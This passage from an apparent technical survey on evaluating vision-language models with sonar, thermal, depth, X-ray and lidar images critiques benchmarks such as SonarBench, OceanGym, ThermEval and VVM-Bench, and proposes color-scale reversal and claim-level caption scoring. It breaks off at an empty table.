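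SonarBench simulates turbidity by altering the camera image. The middle level darkens, blurs and tints the image and adds random noise. The heaviest level keeps the darkening but replaces the noise with larger, patchy disturbances, so the two levels differ in the type of distortion as well as its severity. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out uneven scattering, moving particles, sonar faults and timing differences between the sensors. The sonar image stays the same at every level, which amounts to assuming that turbidity doesn't affect sonar.

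*SonarSweep* (2025), a system for 3D reconstruction, computes murky images from a physical formula:

murky image = J × T^d + (1 − T^d) × B

J is the clear image, T is the share of light that passes through a meter of water, d is the distance in meters, and B is the background light. The formula reproduces the color loss of particular kinds of coastal water. However, the system sets d to 2.5 meters everywhere, so near and far objects fade equally, whereas in real murky water, distant objects fade more.

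For *Sonar-MASt3R*, researchers mounted a sonar and a camera on one robot arm and made real murky water in a tank by stirring up sediment with a water jet. Before each recording, they measured the water's turbidity, which ranged from under 0.5 to over 12 NTU, a standard unit. They made the recordings to test 3D mapping, but adding questions about what the arm was facing would turn them into a small paired test for vision-language models.

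SonarBench also comes from the team that built SonarLLM, the winning model. SonarLLM was trained on other sequences from one of the benchmark's two video collections, and the same software made the murky images for training and testing. Su and colleagues checked that no sequence was used for both training and testing, and their 95% interval for SonarLLM's sonar lead over the tuned Qwen3-VL-8B is 28.1 to 40.5 points. The lead is therefore real on this benchmark, but it would probably shrink on recordings from another sonar.

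The judge model belongs to the same family as several of the models it scored. A second judge, Kimi-K3, agreed with it on 94.3% of 300 answers, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the large gaps. The team that ran the test also built SonarLLM, which could have inflated its lead. This is less of a concern for the general models' low scores, although the team had little reason to look for prompts that would help those models.

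### OceanGym and a second sonar quiz

Xue, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *OceanGym*, tested seven models in a simulated ocean, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models chose which objects were present from a list, and an answer counted only if it was completely right. In 55 scenes they received views in six directions at once, and in 30 they received a sequence of views from a moving vehicle. Each scene appeared in shallow, well-lit water and in deep, dark water. The arrows show accuracy without and with sonar:

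| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average change, seven models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, six directions | 56.4% → 56.4% | 45.5% → 54.5% | −1.3 | 100% → 100% |
| Shallow, sequence | 36.7% → 73.3% | 66.7% → 70.0% | +7.6 | 100% → 100% |
| Deep, six directions | 36.4% → 36.4% | 40.0% → 38.2% | −2.6 | 94.5% → 98.2% |
| Deep, sequence | 13.3% → 33.3% | 36.7% → 36.7% | +2.4 | 86.7% → 90.0% |

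Sonar helped GPT-5.2 considerably in the sequences and not at all in the other scenes. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did worse with sonar in all four settings. Xue and colleagues write that people, unlike the models, "consistently benefit" from sonar, but in deep water people gave three more correct answers out of 85 with it.

The published percentages correspond to 66 correct answers out of 170 for GPT-5.2 without sonar and 83 with it. With sonar, the cases in which it missed every object fell from 40 to 9, but the cases in which it named only wrong objects rose from 37 to 58. Xue and colleagues conclude that sonar helps models notice that something is there but does not help them identify it. Part of the change may be that GPT-5.2 named objects more readily with sonar, because its false reports in scenes with nothing to find also rose, from 2 to 7.

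The sonar version of the prompt also differs from the camera version. It advises the model to consult the sonar image only when the color image is hard to recognize, so a model that follows this advice may ignore the sonar in many scenes. The sonar is simulated, which Xue and colleagues list as a source of error. *OceanGym* also includes navigation tasks, on which the best model averaged 18.4 out of 100 in shallow water and people scored 100. It does not compare navigation with and without sonar, so those scores don't show how sonar affects performance.

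Scores on another quiz are much lower. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OceanPile*, report results on 796 questions about sonar images:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.71% |
| GPT-4o | 5.71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on OceanPile | 19.97% |

The paper describes its questions as multiple choice, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so difficulty reading the images cannot alone explain scores near zero. Models with such scores must be declining to answer, using a format that the judge model rejects, or answering without seeing the options. The scores for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash also don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 796, so these models may have answered a different set of questions. GPT-5's answers would need to be checked before its score of 0.71% could be taken as a measure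 of how well it reads sonar images.

### Datasets that look like sonar tests

Most benchmarks with "underwater" in their description contain no sonar. *UWBench* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 124,983 question-answer pairs about 15,003 underwater camera images from the web, existing datasets and robots. It tests whether a model can cope with murky water and color loss and identify marine species, but not whether it can handle the shadows and missing height in sonar images.

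Sonar data for training and testing are scarcer. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) lists limited training data and a lack of research on robustness among the field's main problems. The largest sonar dataset with text is SeafloorGenAI, which has 696,000 sonar images and about 7 million question-answer pairs. Nguyen, Qiao and colleagues built it from 62 public surveys of the US seabed and describe it in *SeafloorAI* (2024).

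GPT-4 wrote the pairs from text rather than from the images. The text contained measurements, such as the range of depths, the average echo strength and the share of the area that is muddy sand, along with examples from 50 descriptions by marine scientists. The scientists then reviewed samples of 1,000, and the team improved the prompt. Using measurements keeps the answers close to the survey data, but some answers depend on measurements that an image of echo strength doesn't show. The full input has six layers, including depth and location, while a general vision-language model accepts only three color channels. A tester has to remove the questions about missing layers or supply those layers in another form.

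Nguyen and colleagues did not train or test a vision-language model on the pairs. They tested networks that label every pixel with a type of seabed, and found that accuracy was much lower in regions that were not in the training data. One network, UNet-ResNet18, labeled sediment correctly on 78.5% of pixels in regions it was trained on and 34.7% in a new one. For habitats, it was correct on 92.7% and 76.4% of pixels.

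Overlapping images probably inflate the scores in familiar regions. The team cut the maps into squares of 224 by 224 pixels and moved 56 pixels between cuts, so one spot on the seabed can appear in 16 images. It then split these images at random between training and validation, which puts nearly identical images in both sets. The new regions don't have this problem. Anyone building a sonar test from these surveys should therefore keep whole regions out of training and judge the amount of independent evidence by the number of regions, not images.

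## Testing whether the model knows what the pixels measure

In a sonar image, both the layout and the meaning of the pixel values are unfamiliar, so either can cause a wrong answer. Thermal, depth and X-ray images are better for testing a measurement shift because they usually keep a camera-like layout and mainly change what the values mean. X-ray images fit this description least well, because the rays pass through objects and layers overlap in the picture.

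### Naming, recognizing and interpreting

Suppose a model receives a thermal image of three cars parked at night. "What kind of camera took this?" tests whether it can name the sensor. "How many cars are there?" tests whether it can recognize the scene. "Which car was driven most recently?" tests whether it can interpret the pixel values, because the answer depends on which hood is warmest.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which InternVL2, an open model from 2024, correctly names the sensor as a thermal camera but attributes the bright areas to reflected sunlight rather than heat. In another example, Phantom-7B is given a thermal image of a woman using a hot iron and attributes the colors of her hair to the way light interacts with it.

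A correct explanation would not have proved much either, because a model can state that thermal cameras record heat without using the image. A good interpretation question has an answer that depends on the values in the image. The tester should also ask the three kinds of question in separate conversations. Otherwise, a question that mentions "this thermal image" reveals the sensor and adds sensor context to every later question.

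### Questions about how sensors work

*SPARK* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 6,248 questions about photographs and thermal, depth and X-ray images. Some questions are about the scene, including which objects are present, how many there are, where they are and what is happening. Others require reasoning about the context of the image or the physics of the sensor.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 81.6% on scene questions about photographs and 81.7% on those about thermal images. On reasoning questions, its score fell from 91.8% for photographs to 68.2% for thermal images, while GPT-4o's fell much less, from 98.6% to 93.6%. The photographs and thermal images show different scenes, so the results are not paired, but LLaVA's scores are consistent with it recognizing thermal scenes while misinterpreting what the pixels measure.

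VS-TDX, the successor by Chung and colleagues, which an earlier version of their paper called MS-PR, has harder wrong answers. GPT-4o drafted 10,160 questions about 6,791 thermal, depth and X-ray images, and people reviewed them. Many of the wrong options would be plausible for a different sensor, such as a reference to sunlight in a question about heat. GPT-4o's scores on the two benchmarks differ most for depth:

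| Sensor | SPARK, scene | SPARK, sensor physics | VS-TDX, scene | VS-TDX, sensor physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 85.3% | 92.0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |
| Depth | 82.6% | 85.8% | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| X-ray | 81.7% | 82.7% | 70.6% | 79.3% |

The images and questions differ, so the wrong options may not account for the whole fall from 85.8% to 33.6%. But Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.3% on the VS-TDX depth questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the wrong options contributed to its errors. Depth images also have no fixed color convention. Some show near objects as bright and others as dark, so a question about which object is closer may be unanswerable unless the prompt states the scale.

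Chung and colleagues report that 20 people averaged 95.1% on a sample of 45 questions, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score is close to its average over the full benchmark, so the two scores may come from different questions. The human score still shows that people can answer most of the sampled questions.

All ten models in each test date from 2024 or earlier, but a 2025 model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was also weak on depth. Yuan and colleagues ran the original VS-TDX questions on it, and it scored 66.9% on the physics of thermal images, 36.9% on depth and 80.9% on X-rays.

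### Questions that exclude one another

*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) focuses on interpretation rather than naming the sensor, because the prompt states that the second of two images is a thermal image of the same scene. The benchmark has 29 pairs of photographs and thermal images, mostly of pipes, tanks, wiring and buildings, and 1,624 yes-or-no questions. Half the questions use only the photograph.

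Some of the questions cannot all be correctly answered "yes". For example, three questions about one image each list a different order of colors from cold to hot and ask whether it is correct. The right order is black, blue, purple, orange, yellow, white. GPT-4o accepted all three orders. If a tester had asked only about the right one, GPT-4o would have appeared to understand the scale.

Each group of four questions tests one skill on one scene, and a strict score counts a group only if all four answers are correct. Random guessing would pass 6.25% of groups.

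| Model | Photograph only, single questions | Photograph only, groups of four | With thermal image, single questions | With thermal image, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6% | 37.4% | 67.3% | 17.2% |

The low strict scores follow almost directly from the ordinary ones. A model that had a 60.85% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass 0.6085⁴ = 13.7% of the groups, which is close to GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's failure to beat this rate is more telling than the low scores themselves. If it had fully understood some of the thermal images and misread the rest, its correct answers would have clustered in the same groups, and it would have passed more of them.

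Eighteen of the 19 models scored lower on the questions with thermal images. The exception, Chameleon-7B, often failed to answer yes or no. The two sets contain different questions, however, so the gap also reflects how hard it is to judge insulation or find an electrical fault. Moshtaghi and colleagues set their thresholds for statistical significance as if the questions were independent, although all of them come from 29 scenes. GPT-4o refused to answer 28 questions, and these refusals count as wrong answers.

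### Reading a temperature

*ThermEval*, from February 2026, tests 25 models on about 55,000 questions, which range from naming the sensor to reading temperatures in degrees. For the harder tasks, its team photographed 35 adults with a thermal camera and recorded the temperature of every pixel, so the reference answers come from measurements.

Most recent models easily distinguished thermal images from photographs. They could usually also find the color bar beside a thermal image, which shows what temperature each color stands for, and read the numbers at its ends. InternVL3-8B sometimes misplaced the decimal point, reading 33.5 as 335. Counting pedestrians was harder. On one set of street images, human counters were off by 1.73 pedestrians on average and InternVL3-38B by 2.93.

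Interpretation was weaker still. Asked which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, humans were right 84% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74%. The best open model, Llama 3.2, reached 61%, but this may not reflect any ability to compare temperatures. Five other models scored exactly 39%, as they would if each always gave the same answer and that answer was right 39% of the time. Llama 3.2 could then have scored 61% by always giving the opposite answer.

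The temperature estimates need a similar check:

| Average error in °C | Marked spot | Body region | Body region at 2 feet | Body region at 10 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 2.04 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.32 | 1.47 | 2.66 |
| ChartGemma | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

ChartGemma, a small model made for reading charts, matched people in the last two columns, but it detected the color bar no better than chance and failed to name the sensor in any of the recolored thermal images. Skin temperatures vary little, so a model that always gives a typical value can have a small error without reading the image. ThermEval reports no score for such a fixed guess. The marked spots are a better test, because knowing the name of a body part doesn't help there. Gemini 3 Pro beat people on them, which is strong evidence that it can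 match a color to a scale. Its error was also 43% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so older scores on this task are a poor guide to current models.

### Changing the colors but not the data

Drawing the same thermal or X-ray values in a different color map changes how the image looks but not the data, so a model that interprets the image correctly should give the same answer.

ThermEval applies this check only to naming the sensor, and its design is flawed because "thermal" is the right answer for every recolored image. BLIP-2, which tended to call everything thermal, scored 93% and 98% on the two sets of recolored images, while chart models that called everything an ordinary image scored about zero. Adding ordinary photographs recolored the same way would test whether a model can recognize thermal images or just tends to answer "thermal".

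Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, tested medical questions on newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B. They showed each of 64 chest X-rays in gray and in five color maps that also get brighter as the value rises. The prompt told the models to ignore the colors. The team asked for three answers per color map and used this measure:

dependence on the color map = H(all answers) − average H(answers under one map)

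H is entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. If a model always answers "yes" under three maps and "no" under the other three, H is 0.693 for all the answers together and zero within each map, so the dependence is 0.693. If the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" under every map, both terms are 0.693 and the dependence is zero. The subtraction keeps ordinary variation between tries from counting as an effect of color.

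All four models' answers depended on the color map. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one color map reversed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, whereas asking again about the gray image would reverse about four. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% in gray to between 32% and 41% in color, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Recoloring can therefore impair recognition as well as interpretation, so a test of interpretation needs at least one version that leaves the pixels unchanged.

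### Why invented sensors help

A model that answers "bright means hot" may be reading the image or remembering the convention from web pages. X-rays are even better documented, which could explain why models do fairly well on the physics of X-rays and badly on that of depth images. An invented sensor removes this advantage because the model can learn what the sensor's colors mean only from the prompt.

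VVM-Bench, which Yuan and colleagues published in July 2026 together with a training method called VVM-Tuning, has 13,317 multiple-choice questions. It takes thermal, depth and X-ray images from VS-TDX and adds three kinds of picture computed from ordinary images:

- Optical flow pictures, in which color shows the direction and speed of motion.
- "Synthesized 1" pictures, for which an image generator repaints a photograph in the style of a scientific visualization.
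- "Synthesized 2" pictures, for which software turns a photograph gray, remaps its brightness along a random curve, paints it with a color map and may add noise or blur.

The prompts give the synthesized pictures invented meanings, such as hardness or humidity. Red means very hard and purple very soft on the hardness scale, but red means dry and purple humid on the humidity scale, so red marks the high end of one and the low end of the other. A model is unlikely to have learned both rules for such pictures in training. Optical flow is less novel than its role in the benchmark suggests, because computer-vision papers often include optical-flow images.

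Qwen3-VL-8B recognized scenes in 78.0% of the Synthesized 2 questions and correctly answered 91.5% of the questions about their invented meanings. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, scored 62.6% and 84.8%. A model can't normally interpret an object's color without finding the object, so the higher scores on meaning suggest that many of those questions were easy to guess. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that models can guess the answer from the options, especially with a helpful prompt.

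Invented sensors make this guessing easy to measure. Without the paragraph explaining the colors, nobody can know whether red means hard or soft, so scores on questions about the scale should fall to chance. Any score above chance comes from the answer options or from common sense. Yuan and colleagues tested models without the paragraph only on the three real sensors, where models can also use remembered facts.

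Their free-text examples are more revealing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a false-color map and told that red meant high ground and blue meant low ground. It placed the trees on low ground because they looked blue and green. The areas around them were orange and yellow, which meant medium height. The model applied the rule but misread the colors. On another picture, it refused to say whether there was a forest and asked for more context, although the outlines alone were enough to identify one.

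### What a recolored photograph leaves out

Even when an invented meaning for the pixels is completely new to a model, the recolored image is still a photograph. It keeps the original outlines, shadows and textures, and often the printed text. A real sensor removes some of these features and adds others. In a thermal image, the letters on a road sign can vanish if the paint and the background are equally warm, and an empty chair can show a bright patch where someone was just sitting. Ordinary glass blocks most of the infrared that a thermal camera records, so a window that shows a room in a photograph may look like a blank panel.

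The scene scores are consistent with this. Before any extra training, the five models averaged 81.0% accuracy on Synthesized 1 and 74.4% on Synthesized 2, compared with 70.5% to 72.5% on the three real sensors. Optical flow was hardest, at 68.7%. It comes closest to a new sensor because an object's brightness in optical flow images depends on its motion, so a parked car can disappear. The questions differ between picture types, so these gaps are only a rough guide.

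The invented values are also unrelated to the objects. A recolored pillow can be "very hard" because it was bright in the photograph. This helps test whether a model follows a stated rule, since the model can't rely on common sense. It doesn't test whether the model can interpret values as an inspector must, by combining them with knowledge of how a pump or an electrical joint normally heats up. A high score on invented sensors shows that a model can apply a new color scale, but not that it could work with a real instrument it has never encountered.

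### What sensor context adds

SPARK (Yu et al.) and VVM-Bench (Yuan et al.) both test models with and without sensor context. SPARK adds one sentence that names the sensor, while VVM-Bench adds a paragraph on what the sensor measures and how to read its colors.

| Test | Model | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, thermal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 81.0% |
| SPARK, thermal | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 94.0% |
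| SPARK, depth | GPT-4o | 85.8% | 99.6% |
| SPARK, X-ray | GPT-4o | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| VVM-Bench, thermal | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| VVM-Bench, depth | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| VVM-Bench, X-ray | Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3% | 83.1% |

Naming the sensor in the prompt helped most with depth images and barely helped with X-rays, which models probably recognize without being told. Yu and colleagues conclude that models have already learned facts about sensors but don't fully apply them, which fits the results because the added sentence gives only the sensor's name. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and InternVL2 all scored exactly 99.6% on depth images once the prompt named the sensor, so the name may be enough to pick the right option without using the image.

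The VVM-Bench context paragraph reveals more about the answers. For thermal images, it explains that hot things usually look reddish or bright, and one question is whether a figure is warmer than its surroundings. Testing the model with the context but no image would show how much the text contributes. Testing it with the wrong context, such as a prompt that calls a depth image thermal, would show whether it detects the conflict.

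ThermEval's results suggest that describing thermal images to a model helps it name the sensor but not measure temperature. The description raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at naming the sensor from 71% to 96% on one dataset. But the model's average error on body temperatures at 2 feet rose from 1.05 to 1.63 °C, and InternVL3-14B's rose from 1.01 to 2.04 °C. The added text may have made the models less likely to answer with a typical skin temperature, which is a good guess on this task.

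For practical use, the context should give the scale of the actual image, for example "black is 20 °C and white is 40 °C". Many thermal cameras can also show hot things as dark, in which case telling the model that bright means hot would mislead it.

### Reversing the color scale

A stronger test changes what the colors mean and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to charts, including some with continuous color bars. They found that models were much better at keeping an answer when a change preserved the legend's meaning than at updating the answer when the meaning changed.

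For a thermal version, take an image of two identical mugs, with the left one purple and the right one yellow. Identical mugs matter because common sense would give the answer for a kettle and a glass of ice water. The tester makes four versions and asks which mug is hotter:

| Version | Left mug | Right mug | Scale in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Purple | Yellow | Yellow is hot | Right |
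| Scale reversed | Purple | Yellow | Yellow is cold | Left |
| Colors reversed | Yellow | Purple | Yellow is hot | Left |
| Both reversed | Yellow | Purple | Yellow is cold | Right |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most important. Both use the same image, so neither blur nor unfamiliar colors can explain a failure to change the answer. If the image contains a color bar, the tester has to crop it out or reverse it as well, or the bar will contradict the prompt.

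Suppose a model answers both versions for 100 scenes, with these invented results:

| | Scale reversed: right | Scale reversed: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: right** | 30 | 55 |
| **Original: wrong** | 5 | 10 |

The model scores 85% on the original images, which looks good, and 35% with the scale reversed. With only two possible answers, being right on one version and wrong on the other means giving the same answer twice, so the model failed to change its answer in 60 scenes. It changed correctly in 30 scenes and in the wrong direction in 10. A fair score subtracts the wrong changes from the correct ones:

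response to the scale = share with both right − share with both wrong = 30% − 10% = 20%

A model that always follows the scale scores 100% on this measure, and random guessing averages zero. A model that never changes its answer also scores zero, however accurate it is on the original images. Ordinary accuracy over both versions would hide this failure, because such a model gets exactly half of its answers right.

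The other two versions help explain a low score. A model that always treats yellow as hot changes its answer when the colors change but not when the scale does, while a model that always picks the mug on the right never changes its answer. As in the X-ray study by Vohra and colleagues, the tester should also repeat the original question several times, because some answers will change by chance. The tester can also remove the scale to check whether the model responds that it can't be sure.

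The test works for temperatures in degrees too. On an evenly spaced scale from 20 to 40 °C, reversing the scale changes a reading t to

new reading = 20 + 40 − t

so a forehead that read 34 °C should now read 26 °C. A model that answers "37 °C" both times is relying on what it knows about people. If it answers 35 °C and then 31 °C, its reading has moved by 4 of the expected 8 degrees, or half as far as it should. The tester should choose points near the ends of the scale, because a reading of 30 °C stays the same when the scale is reversed.

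## Finding errors in detailed descriptions

A test question covers only what the tester has already thought of. If no question mentions a dog, the test cannot show that the model would report a dog where there is none. A request for a detailed description doesn't specify what to mention, so it can reveal mistakes that no list of answer options would have included.

Answer options can also hide how a model interprets an image. When Yang and colleagues removed the options from ODI-Bench's direction questions, the models rarely gave directions from the viewer's position. Instead, they described where things were relative to one another, as if the panorama were an ordinary flat picture.

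### Types of error

| Error | Example | Why multiple choice can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | A fish in a sonar image that contains only speckle | No question mentions a fish |
| Duplicated object | Two cars behind the viewer, where the seam has cut one car in half | "Is there a car?" still gets a correct yes |
| Detail the sensor can't record | A green roof in an infrared image | A careful tester doesn't ask about color |
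| Wrong direction | A distant rock in a sonar image, described as floating above a near one | A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time |
| Omission | A street panorama described without its cyclist | A question about the cyclist points it out |
| Unsupported narration | "A peaceful evening" for a lidar scan | The options contain no moods or stories |

Several of these errors appear in *TexLiDAR* (Cohen, Orfaig and Bobrovsky, 2025), in captions written by Florence-2, a small Microsoft model. The team's lidar scanner also produces gray panoramas of 2,048 by 128 pixels. These include ambient images, which record near-infrared light already present in the scene, and reflectivity images, which record how strongly each surface returns the laser. The team cut each ambient panorama into left, front, right and back views, had Florence-2 caption each one, and merged the captions into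 one description.

For one reflectivity image, Florence-2 described a house at night "illuminated by the moonlight". The scanner supplies its own light, so a reflectivity image does not show whether it is day or night. Cohen and colleagues report that the model often mistook reflectivity images for night scenes because they are black and white. For the ambient image of the same place, the model described a large rock in a field and left out the house, which is partly behind trees. The merged description of another scene attributes a "dreamy, ethereal quality" to one view, which is an unsuitable comment for a lidar image.

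Cutting a panorama into views can also produce duplicates, because a car that crosses the boundary between two views may appear in both captions. But *Panoramic Scene Understanding* notes that a single caption for a whole 360-degree image tends to leave things out or become generic, because the image contains so much more than an ordinary photograph.

Cohen and colleagues show example captions but no caption scores, so their work doesn't measure how common the errors are. *MonoIR-RS* counts one type of error by searching captions of infrared aerial and satellite views for color words. Before any training on infrared images, 16.0% of the captions from H2RSVLM, a model for aerial and satellite views, contained a word like "green" or "blue", compared with 3.8% for InstructBLIP and 3.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After fine-tuning on captions written for infrared images, the rate fell to zero for all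 six models tested.

The same project searched captions for claims about heat, such as "hot" or "heat source". These appeared in 28.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions before fine-tuning and 0.4% afterward. None of the claims had any support, because an image generator had made the infrared images from color ones, without any temperature measurements.

Word counts like these are an easy first check, but they don't measure whether a caption is correct. A model that wrote "a grayscale scene with strong contrast" for every image would score perfectly on both counts. Shorter captions may also explain part of the improvement, since InstructBLIP's shrank from 57 words to 17. When the fine-tuned models had to explain the visual evidence for an answer, unsupported physical claims reappeared in 19.9% of their responses. Any repeat of the color search would need to match whole words, because "infrared" contains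 "red".

### Scoring claim by claim

A fuller check breaks each description into claims and compares them with what is known about the scene:

1. Ask for the description without hints. A suitable prompt is "Describe this image in detail, including the objects, how many there are and where they are." It should not name the sensor or list possible objects, because models tend to repeat listed objects that aren't there. A separate run can add sensor context.
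2. Split the description into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "Two red cars are parked on the left" contains a claim that there are parked cars, and further claims about their number, color and position.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable, and note which fact about the scene decides it. A claim is uncheckable if the sensor image cannot settle it.
4. Calculate the scores below.
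5. Repeat all of this with the paired photograph, using the same prompt and length limit.

The two main scores are

precision = supported claims / (supported claims + contradicted claims)

coverage = reference facts stated correctly / all reference facts

A description loses precision when the model invents details and coverage when it omits them. Both scores are necessary because a model that writes only "there is a road" can have perfect precision but low coverage. The reference facts should include only what the sensor image shows.

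Older methods compare the words of a caption with those of a reference caption, which works poorly for long texts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) scored captions from 14 models both by word matching and by claims. Qwen3.5-4B came last by word matching, with a precision of 0.313, and first by claims, with 0.879. Its captions averaged about 5,200 characters and 18 claims, compared with about 750 characters and 13 claims for InternVL3.5-4B. Most of the extra text therefore asserted little but lowered the word-matching score.

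Researchers disagree about how to score claims that can't be checked. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* excludes them when calculating precision, as the formula above does. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) generally treat a new fact as a hallucination if the image can't confirm it, for example when a description says that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand. The strict score in *DisasterVLG* (2026) gives no credit for details that are missing from the reference, even if they are visible in the image.

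When a description of a sensor image includes details missing from the reference, a tester can first check them against the image and then report the share that remains uncheckable next to precision. References are incomplete, so counting every missing detail as an error is too harsh. Leaving out uncheckable claims is too lenient by itself, because claims about color or moonlight are among the errors the test is meant to find.

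Duplicated objects need a special rule. *DisasterVLG* lets several claims match the same fact, counting the fact only once toward coverage but each matching claim toward precision. A model that reports the two halves of one car as two cars could therefore gain precision from its mistake. To prevent this, the tester should match each reported object to a different real one and mark any leftover reported objects as contradicted.

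Coverage can also be measured with questions. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a judge model answers human-checked questions about an image using only the caption. The share of correct answers shows how much of the scene the caption conveys. This method suits sonar and lidar well because the judge never has to interpret the sensor image.

### A constructed example

Suppose a delivery robot's lidar scan becomes a range image covering the full circle around the robot. A 360-degree camera takes a photograph at the same moment, with the same layout and seam. From the photograph and the 3D points, a person lists 14 facts that the range image shows. A model receives the range image and writes this invented description:

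"The scene is a city street at night. A red van stands about 12 meters ahead, and two cars are parked behind. A pedestrian on the right is walking a dog. Two trees stand in front of a building."

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This is a city street | Supported | |
| 2. It is night | Uncheckable | The scanner supplies its own light |
| 3. A van is ahead | Supported | |
| 4. The van is red | Uncheckable | A range image has no color |
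| 5. The van is about 12 meters away | Supported | |
| 6. A car is parked behind | Supported | |
| 7. A second car is parked behind | Contradicted | It is the other half of the same car |
| 8. There is a pedestrian | Supported | |
| 9. The pedestrian is on the right | Contradicted | The pedestrian is on the left |
| 10. The pedestrian has a dog | Contradicted | There is no dog |
| 11. There are two trees | Supported | |
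| 12. A building stands behind the trees | Supported | |

Seven claims are supported, three are contradicted and two are uncheckable. Precision is 7/10, or 70%, and the uncheckable share is 2/12, or 17%. Counting the uncheckable claims as errors would lower precision to 7/12, or 58%.

The supported claims cover seven of the 14 facts, so coverage is 50%. The model got the pedestrian's position wrong and left out the other six facts: a bicycle, a bench, a lamppost, a traffic sign, a low wall and a scooter. If the scooter blocks the robot's path, leaving it out matters more than the other five omissions, so the tester should report coverage of obstacles separately.

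The photograph shows that the van is white, so the model's claim about the van's color is false. The claim still belongs under "uncheckable", because the model would have had no better evidence for "white", and marking the claim against the photograph would reward lucky guesses.

Suppose the model makes 13 claims about the photograph, of which 11 are supported, one is contradicted and one is uncheckable. Ten of the supported claims match facts on the shared list, and the other gives the van's color. Precision is 11/12, or 92%, and coverage is 10/14, or 71%. Precision is therefore 22 points lower on the range image than on the photograph, and coverage is 21 points lower.

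Comparing the errors for the two images helps to locate their causes. If the one contradicted claim about the photograph is again the second car, the seam probably caused that error, and a better lidar rendering would not fix it. The dog and the wrong direction appear only with the range image, which suggests that the measurement shift or the missing detail caused them. One scene is too little to establish either cause, so a test needs many scenes, with the uncertainty calculated over scenes rather than claims.

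### When short answers and descriptions disagree

In SonarBench, Su and colleagues rated whether each caption was good enough to accept:

| Model | Sonar | Camera, clear | Camera, turbid | Camera, heavily turbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0% | 23.3% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 4.0% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| NAUTILUS-7B | 12.0% | 18.7% | 22.7% | 14.0% |
| SonarLLM | 33.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 14.7% |

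With 150 captions per cell, 8.0% is 12 acceptable captions. Qwen3-VL-8B's 15-point gap between sonar and the clear camera has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But more than three-quarters of its captions of clear camera images also failed, so either the task is hard for the model even without sonar, or the scoring rule is strict.

SonarLLM answered 72.0% of the short sonar questions correctly but wrote an acceptable caption only a third of the time. The tuned Qwen3-VL-8B did better than the original on short sonar questions but no better on captions. Short-answer scores therefore overstated how well these models could describe images unprompted. The caption scores deserve more caution, however, because the check with a second judge covered recognition and the mixed questions but not captions. A pass-or-fail label also doesn't show whether a rejected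 caption mentioned a diver who wasn't there or only left out a rope.

*SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) separates the types of failure better. It tested 29 models on faults in aerial and satellite images, such as blur, cloud cover, missing scan lines and radar speckle. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the faults and wrote inspection reports. A judge model called Prometheus compared each report with a reference and gave it 0 to 2 points each for completeness, correctness and faithfulness. A report loses correctness points for contradicting the reference and faithfulness points for adding unsupported claims.

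Ovis2.5-9B, a small open model, answered 43.1% of the single-image questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.8%. Their reports scored almost the same, with 4.75 out of 6 for Ovis and 4.71 for Gemini. Across the 20 models with both single-image scores in the main results, the correlation between question and report scores is about 0.5, so a multiple-choice score is a rough guide to the quality of a model's reports but can be badly wrong for a particular model.

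Zhong and colleagues describe a "fluency illusion", in which a report sounds confident but gets the fault wrong. InternVL3.5-14B scored 1.88 for faithfulness, close to the human score of 1.92, but only 0.81 for correctness, compared with 1.57 for people. Its reports seldom strayed from the subject, but they often misjudged how severe a fault was or named the wrong one. For example, a report might call radar speckle ordinary random noise. A test only for invented objects would miss these errors.

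The largest disagreement appeared when models compared two images of the same place:

| | Questions, one image | Questions, two images | Report, one image | Report, two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
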